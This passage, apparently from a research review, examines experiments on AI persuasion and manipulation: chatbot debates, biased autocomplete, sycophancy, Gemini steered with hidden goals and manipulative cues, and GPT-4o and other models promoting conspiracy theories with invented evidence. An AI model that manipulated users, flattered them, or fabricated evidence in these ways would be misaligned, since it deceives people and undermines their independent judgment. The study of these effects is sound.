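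The human debaters had advantages. They chose the ten policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The study measured both human and AI persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
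|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

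In the earlier experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write rather than from subtler rhetoric. The average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, dropped more than their ratings of its empathy. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the researchers restricted both at once. The format may also have held the humans back, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while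 waiting for a reply, and canvassers who are good in person may be less good at typing.

The finding also raises a problem for independent thinking. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to between two and three a minute, more than most people could check. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

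### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider from 45 to 57 takes little effort, so in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, they told AI models to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive campaign updates, and submitted the form.

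The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, participants also gave the campaigning organisation 8 pence more of their bonus payment. In a similar test in the debater study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

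In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to +0.5, and the range is wider with eight. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with.

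The comparison between strategies is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. A woman who has always opposed facial recognition and signs after a ten-minute chat has acted on her own values, and an experiment that measured only her opinion would have recorded almost no influence. Someone who did not support the petition and signs it without coming to support it is a more worrying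 case. Researchers need to measure both opinion and action in each participant to tell these cases apart.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

AI can change opinions while helping someone write, as well as by arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side.

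In a later survey, 45 percent of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. On average, each assistant shifted attitudes towards its own side by about 0.2 standard deviations and the posts by about 0.5. Scoring only the posts would therefore have overestimated how much the writers' opinions changed, because some people accept a sentence without adopting the opinion in it. Readers can make the same mistake, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI assistance changes what they think a writer believes.

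*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which tested whether the suggestions persuade people only through the arguments they contain. One group wrote about standardised testing with biased suggestions, while another read the AI's arguments as a list before writing alone. The suggestions had the stronger effect, shifting opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who had no help. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference.

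Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted no suggestions. This finding is less reliable than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how this influence happens in *Reactive Writers* (2026). They watched replays of writing sessions with 19 participants and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion appeared before they had finished searching, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with it. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence,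 but they had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested.

The logs support this account. People with the assistant accepted about 31 percent of their text from it but saved only about 7.5 percent of their time, which suggests that reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time they saved by typing less. The topics in the suggestions also predicted the topics in the essays, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for accepted text. People's own choice of topics may explain part of that link, since the assistant continued whatever they had started to write. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people assigned the favourable one.

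In Konigsberg's terms, most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants failed to notice displacement. They called the biased suggestions balanced and reasonable. Even among participants whose own opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent noticed the slant.

### Agreement that hardens a view

An AI system can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or endorses whatever they already seem to think. The standard experiment is hard to apply to sycophancy because the AI pushes different users in different directions.

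Take 100 people, half of whom rate the driving charge at 70 and half at 30. A flattering chatbot tells each of them how right they are, and they move to 78 and 22. The average stays at 50, because the opposite shifts cancel out. The solution is to record which way each person leans before the chat, and then compare the gap between the two camps with the same gap in a control group:

$$\text{effect on the gap} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{for}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{against}})_{\text{AI}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{for}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{against}})_{\text{control}}$$

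where each $\bar{Y}$ is a camp's average final score. With the AI, the gap is 78 − 22 = 56. The control group matters here because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. Suppose the control camps drift from 70 and 30 to 68 and 32, a gap of 36. The chatbot has then widened the gap by 20 points, not the 16 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

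In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used this measure with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Their standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the camps 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected AI advice to push the camps apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the camps converged less, but they ended up no further apart than the camps among people who had no chat.

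Their explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still pick up useful information. In decisions with a correct answer, the chatbot did improve accuracy. But convergence can also be a sign of less independent thinking. When a decision depends on personal values, two people who started far apart may end up closer because each learned something or because both drifted towards the model's preference, and we can't tell which happened from the size of the gap between them.

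Other experiments have found that attitudes harden, as those researchers expected. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them.

The chatbots produced most of this effect by presenting facts from only one side, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* had no effect on attitudes, and only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. The two papers' results are therefore more similar than their titles suggest.

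The choice of control group also matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship than those who talked to a model designed not to be sycophantic. Because both groups used an AI, the result shows the effect of sycophancy, not the effect of consulting an AI instead of thinking alone.

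People can become more confident in a view without changing it. Someone who already rates the charge at 98 has almost no room to go higher, but can still go from fairly sure to certain. Researchers need a separate question about confidence to detect this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The researchers recorded whether each person found the rule and, separately, how confident they were, which let them identify people who grew more confident in a wrong answer.

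### Errors in this kind of experiment

A participant who hears a chatbot praise the driving charge and then sees the same three statements again can guess what the researchers are looking for. She may raise her rating to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. A neutral control chat doesn't remove this effect, because participants who chat about houseplants get no clue about which answer the researchers want.

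Researchers can make the aim harder to guess. Jakesch and colleagues put other questions between the writing task and the main question, and Williams-Ceci's team hid their main questions among unrelated topics. Researchers can also ask participants what they thought the study was about. In the social media experiment, only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. For a more direct check, researchers can tell a random subset of participants which result they hope for. If that group's ratings barely differ from the other participants' ratings, a wish to please can't explain a 10-point effect.

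Asking participants for their opinion at the start can reveal the study's aim or commit them to an answer. Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants after the task what they had thought before it, but the assistant had shifted those answers too. Williams-Ceci's team solved this better in their second experiment by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task.

Long follow-ups offer another check, since few people would keep up a polite answer for months. In September 2026, the debater study's researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. That argument applies only to the 1.9 points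 that remained. The other 11 could have been real changes of mind that faded, or just politeness.

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a single rating taken right after a chat is a poor guide to what people will believe on election day. A petition signature, however, stays in place even after the opinion behind it has weakened. To measure properly how much an effect fades, researchers have to question the control group again too, and compare the early and late effects in the same people.

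People also drop out, and those who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 people in the persuasion group finish, but only 940 of the 1,000 in the control group. The persuasion group then includes about 20 people who would have quit the control chat. Researchers can recalculate the effect twice, first without the persuasion group's 20 highest final scores and then without its 20 lowest. If those scores were all 100 or all 0, the 10-point effect would become about 9 or about 11. These two limits are called Lee bounds. In the debater study, AI's lead over humans was above zero at both limits. A simpler method, used in the 2025 experiments, is to assume that everyone who left kept their original opinion.

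Payment is harder to correct for. Participants in these experiments are paid to have a conversation that most people would never start. In the 2025 study, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests some interest. However, they had already signed up for a paid survey. If a campaign messages 10,000 people and 2 percent of them stay for a full conversation, a 10-point effect on those 200 people averages 0.2 points across everyone contacted. Researchers can estimate this average effect by inviting people without payment, counting how many take part, and measuring opinions among everyone they invited.

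## Telling fair persuasion from manipulation

Suppose two people discuss the driving charge with a chatbot. Nadia first rates the charge at 20 out of 100. The chatbot tells her that the money would pay for the bus she takes to work. She confirms this in the council's plan and raises her rating to 80. Owen starts at 45. The chatbot hints that only selfish parents oppose the charge, and he moves to 48 without thinking much about it. Nadia's rating changed twenty times as much as Owen's, but she learned something, while the chatbot manipulated him.

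A test that counts only opinion change ranks these two conversations in the wrong order, and it would also make a good teacher look dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, uses such a test. It treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation" and reports success rates between 82 and 99 percent for six models.

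To tell fair persuasion from manipulation, researchers can examine how the AI changed someone's mind, compare the change with what happens in a procedure that most people consider fair, or check whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs.

### Engaging reason or getting around it

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person room to think them over. The attempt succeeds only if the reasons hold up to that person's scrutiny. A manipulator avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is one form of manipulation, but nudging, which changes how options are laid out, is not.

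Definitions differ on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Bengio and colleagues write that experts often define it as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which draws on the philosophers Robert Noggle and Daniel Susser, stresses the pursuit of an undisclosed goal that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation often works covertly.

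A guilt trip such as "After all I've done for you" hides very little, but it works by making someone feel guilty rather than by appealing to their judgment. Concealment also wasn't the whole problem in Williams-Ceci's autocomplete experiments, where people who knew about the bias still drifted towards it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* therefore treats concealment, exploiting weaknesses and targeting the individual as features of manipulation that need not all be present. This is more useful for measurement than a strict definition, because a researcher can record each feature separately.

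Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. **Process harm** is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and any manipulation attempt causes it, even a failed one. **Outcome harm** occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that disadvantages them. If the man at the gym had laughed at the fake deadline and walked out, the chatbot would have caused only process harm. An honest adviser who recommends a fund that later collapses has caused a bad outcome without manipulating anyone. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, but a company testing an unreleased model can observe how it behaves much more easily than what consequences that behaviour will eventually have.

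### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

To measure both process and outcome, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, and all tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as ending a tax break for private schools. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and one with fewer side effects.

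The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- With **explicit steering**, people talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- With **non-explicit steering**, Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
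- In the **control condition**, people turned over information cards that also favoured one option.

Both AI groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try their chosen supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers said so at the end.

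People who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already leaned the right way counted as more convinced if they covered at least half of the remaining distance, for example by moving from 60 to 80. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, but their counts also give percentages:

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
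|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where both AI groups switched and invested significantly more often than the card group. In policy, people who talked to Gemini were more likely to switch and to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only explicit steering made people switch more often than the cards did. Fewer people became more convinced with non-explicit steering than with the cards (50 percent against 58 percent).

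The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more willing to sign up or give up money, although fewer of them became more convinced. A company that tested its model only on British opinions about schools would learn little about how it affects Indian investors.

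These are measures of persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues call them, because a person may have switched funds for good reasons. The study doesn't show whether switching left anyone worse off.

### Counting manipulative tactics

For process harm, the researchers counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
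- sowing doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A model judge (a language model prompted to label conversations) checked every reply Gemini gave in the policy experiments. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Gemini therefore sometimes used manipulative tactics to reach its goal even when nobody had asked it to use them.

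The reliability of these rates depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right on 94.8 percent of clear examples that academic experts had labelled. It matched human raters on only 57.3 percent of a harder set, which the researchers built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Humans also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. When experts labelled a small sample of them, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

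Better prompting may not fix this, because a transcript doesn't always contain the facts the judge needs. The study defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. To label a warning about a supplement's side effects, the judge has to know how dangerous those side effects are.

The researchers also ran simulated conversations with a second language model as the user. When Gemini's only task was to help this user decide, the judge flagged 1.9 percent of replies. False alarms on ordinary helpful text therefore probably explain little of the 8.8 percent, although a model that argues for one side will produce more borderline sentences. Cue rates were much higher with simulated users than with real people, at 64.5 percent under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. A developer who relied on simulations alone would have overestimated how often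 Gemini manipulates real people.

### Did the manipulation work?

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue, but in the policy experiments it made no detectable difference to beliefs, petitions or donations. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour doesn't reliably predict its success, so evaluators have to measure both.

That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective. In the policy domain, 49 percent of people switched under explicit steering and 46 percent under non-explicit steering. With about 500 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +10 percentage points, so the extra cues may have added nothing or may have changed the minds of as many as one person in ten.

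Finance and health give more reason for caution. Explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on three of the eight outcomes in these subjects, and the gap for switching supplements was 14 points. But the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they did not report rates of manipulative cues for finance or for health, where the instruction to manipulate seems to have mattered most.

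Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with people changing their minds in the policy conversations. People did so less often when Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it had maligned an out-group or sown doubt about their surroundings. But Gemini chose its tactics as the conversation went on and may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting, so the result doesn't show that guilt trips backfire. To find out which cues work, researchers would have to assign individual cues at random.

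*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) did vary the tactics, showing 120 people AI replies that invoked authority, urgency, social pressure or moral duty, along with neutral versions. An index of "behavioural vulnerability" averaged 0.22 for neutral replies and 0.58 for appeals to authority. However, the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reactions, so it doesn't show how many more people complied. The paper also gives two different correlations between manipulation strength and this index, 0.71 and 0.90. Its results are weak evidence to weigh against a study of 10,101 people.

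### What the cards leave open

The comparison between the AI groups and the card group has a different problem, because Gemini answered questions, responded to objections and kept talking, and the cards did none of this. If 46 percent of people switch after a chat and 31 percent after reading cards, the 15-point gap combines the effects of conversation and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth may have helped people in the finance experiments engage with technical details, which would be a form of learning.

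Other experiments suggest that interactivity matters, but perhaps not very much. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared an AI dialogue with a single AI-written message, both aimed at people who believed a conspiracy theory. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 percent). But the AI had tailored the message to the reasons each person gave, while everyone in the same card condition read the same text.

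The comparison with Gemini also depends on the quality of the cards. In health, where the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, 46 percent of readers switched. In policy, where they presented them as summaries of top search results, only 31 percent did, so the baseline for Gemini was lower.

The cards also favored one side but were presented as neutral research, so they too were manipulative by the hidden-aim definition. A better test of manipulation would add a group that talks to an equally fluent AI that states its goal and argues only with accurate evidence. If 45 percent of that group switched, compared with 49 percent under explicit steering, manipulation would have added 4 percentage points, regardless of how many people switched with the cards.

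### Borrowing a fair procedure

Researchers can compare an AI system's influence with that of a process that people on different sides already accept as fair, instead of judging the system's tactics. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about a set of proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them. They then question competing experts and answer the survey again.

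*DeliberationBench* (2026) used results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on voting, climate, taxes, benefits and chatbot behaviour. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed proposals from the polls with their model, while the rest chatted about travel. The researchers asked people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not instruct the model to persuade anyone.

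The benchmark compares average changes in support across proposals. Suppose deliberation raised support for new nuclear plants and lowered support for a monthly cash grant. A model does well if its users' support also rises for the plants and falls for the grant, so nobody has to decide in advance which policy is right.

On average, people who talked to the models tended to shift their opinions in the same direction as people who deliberated. The association was statistically significant for the proposals on American politics and on chatbots, and there was no sign of it among people who had discussed travel. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

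Polarisation, however, fell only in the deliberative polls. In the polls on American politics, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). The spread of individual opinions also fell in the polls but rose slightly after the AI conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy may be responsible but haven't tested this. Another possibility is that people soften their views when they meet someone who holds the opposite view, which can't happen in a private chat with a machine.

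In a plain-language article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say the benchmark assumes that deliberative polls change minds mainly through good influences, such as new information and reflection. It also assumes that a different random sample would have changed its views in a similar way. Organisers have to make choices about the briefing materials, and results go out of date. The team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

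A more basic limitation is that the benchmark observes a fair procedure only on the human side. For the AI, it records only people's final views. A chatbot that invented a perfect safety record for nuclear plants could therefore score as well as one that described the real record. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance.

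They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A well-informed model might sometimes influence people better than a weekend of deliberation would, so a perfect correlation isn't the goal. A model rewarded for matching could also learn to push people towards known answers by whatever means worked. The benchmark is more useful as a warning sign. If a model's influence were unrelated to the effect of deliberation, or opposite to it, that would be a reason to investigate.

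### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure whether the AI made people's beliefs more accurate. Conspiracy theories suit this test because most of the popular ones are false.

The best-known example is the experiment behind the 16.5-point drop that Bengio and colleagues call "arguably beneficial persuasion" in their table. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

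Even true claims could have persuaded people for the wrong reasons, for instance if people gave in because the AI seemed patient and neutral. *Just the Facts* tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants started out strongly convinced, with an average belief of about 82 out of 100.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
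| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange was a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied more on stories and on the harm that conspiracy theories do to others. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. In a second experiment, people who chatted about something unrelated lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so even the 3.8-point drop is partly ordinary drift.

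Blind trust in machines also seems to explain little of the effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's data, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still about 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

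This evidence helps to show that, by the process standard, the persuasion in the original experiment was much closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation. The AI used accurate claims, and its effect depended on evidence and persisted when people knew the AI's goal.

### Talking people into them

It would be reassuring if evidence worked only in favour of the truth. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In four experiments, they randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

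| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, with instructions to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence, and it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a chat with standard GPT-4o, which supplied fabricated evidence.

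Large shifts more often favoured the truth, which the averages do not show. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media.

People's impressions of the arguments offered little protection against false claims. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments *for* the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. Across all four experiments, the ratings favoured the debunking AI, but the size of that advantage did not depend on how many of the AI's claims were false. Someone can weigh the evidence carefully and still reach a false conclusion if the evidence is made up, so researchers studying persuasion have to check the AI's honesty as well as the listener's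 reasoning.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by more than half and hardly affected debunking. The rise shrank partly because in about 15 percent of conversations the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and lowered belief by 14 points.

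Checking each claim separately isn't enough, however, because true claims can still mislead. When the AI was instructed to be truthful, 94 percent of its claims for the conspiracy theory were not rated false, but belief in the theory still rose. The AI could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements together to imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. For example, "The company's director met the minister in March, and the company won the contract in April" may be true but misleading if the minister had no say over contracts.

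### True beliefs by bad means

The accuracy standard has the opposite weakness, because it rewards lies that lead people to true beliefs. When GPT-4o's safeguards were removed, nearly 12 percent of its claims *against* conspiracy theories were false. Someone who gave up a theory because of a study the AI invented now holds a more accurate belief, but bases it on fake evidence. If they find out, they may go back to the theory and distrust the real evidence too.

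The participant who believed in the chemical spraying shows another problem. After the experiment, a second AI corrected the false claims, as it did for everyone the first AI had argued into a theory, and the participant's confidence fell from 99 percent to 10 percent. Corrections generally worked well, leaving people in the first experiment about 6 points *less* convinced than when they started. The participant ended up with the more accurate belief, but had followed whichever AI spoke last to opposite conclusions in one sitting. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that its AI conversations made people believe misinformation less but did not give them a lasting ability to spot it on their own.

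Researchers also can't apply the accuracy standard to questions of value. Facts can inform an opinion on whether private schools deserve a tax break, but no fact-checker can mark that opinion right or wrong. On such questions, researchers have to judge persuasion by its process or by comparison with a fair procedure.

Where facts do exist, evaluators can test how far the same AI moves people both towards and away from the better-supported view, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did. Standard GPT-4o moved people 12.9 points towards that view and 11.9 points away from it, an advantage of only 1 point for the truth. With the truthfulness instruction, the advantage grew to 6.4 points. A developer who tested only debunking would have seen the effect fall from 12.9 to 11.0 points and might have concluded that the instruction made the model slightly worse.

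## Measuring whether people check AI answers

An AI system's false claims do less damage if its users catch them. To measure how often users catch them, researchers give people questions with known answers, let them consult an AI, and secretly control whether the AI is right. People who check the AI's answers should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. If people don't check, their accuracy will rise and fall with the AI's.

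An experiment on whether people check AI answers needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because someone who rejects every wrong answer may be rejecting every answer. It also needs a control group that works without AI.

Many researchers ask people to answer a question first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. The procedure shows who changed their answer, but making people think before they see the AI's answer is also a standard way to reduce reliance on AI. Two-step experiments may therefore underestimate how readily people accept AI answers in ordinary use. A one-step experiment, which shows the AI's answer from the start, avoids this problem, but researchers can't tell whether someone who gives the same answer as the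 AI accepted it or reached it alone.

### Scoring reliance

Reliance means using an AI's answer in place of, or ahead of, one's own. When answers are numbers, researchers can measure it with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a woman guesses that a museum has 40 rooms, the AI says 80, and she settles on 70. She has moved 30 of the 40 rooms towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer. (If her first guess had also been 80, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers have to leave such cases out.)

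The 0.75 doesn't show whether she was wise to move. If the museum has 78 rooms, the AI helped her, and if it has 42, the AI misled her. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so researchers have to score right and wrong advice separately. In this invented example, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions in two steps:

| | AI right (50 questions) | AI wrong (50 questions) |
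|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 30 | 30 |
| First answer was wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 15 | 18 |
| Final answer was right | 45 (90%) | 12 (24%) |

People followed correct advice in 15 of the 20 cases where they initially disagreed with it, or 75 percent. They overruled wrong advice in 12 of 30 such cases, or 40 percent. Researchers call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both leave out the questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance, which would give 38 cases out of 50, although in 20 of them the person had already made the same mistake.

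Two other measures have nearly opposite meanings. The **accuracy gap** is how much more accurate people's final answers are when the AI is right than when it is wrong, here 90 − 24 = 66 points. A large accuracy gap means people's results depend heavily on the AI. The **following gap** is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice, here 75 − 60 = 15 points. A large following gap means people can tell good advice from bad.

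These measures assume a question with one correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that in open conversation, a user may have no first answer to record, and may accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, or whether the user achieved their goal.

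### Cognitive surrender

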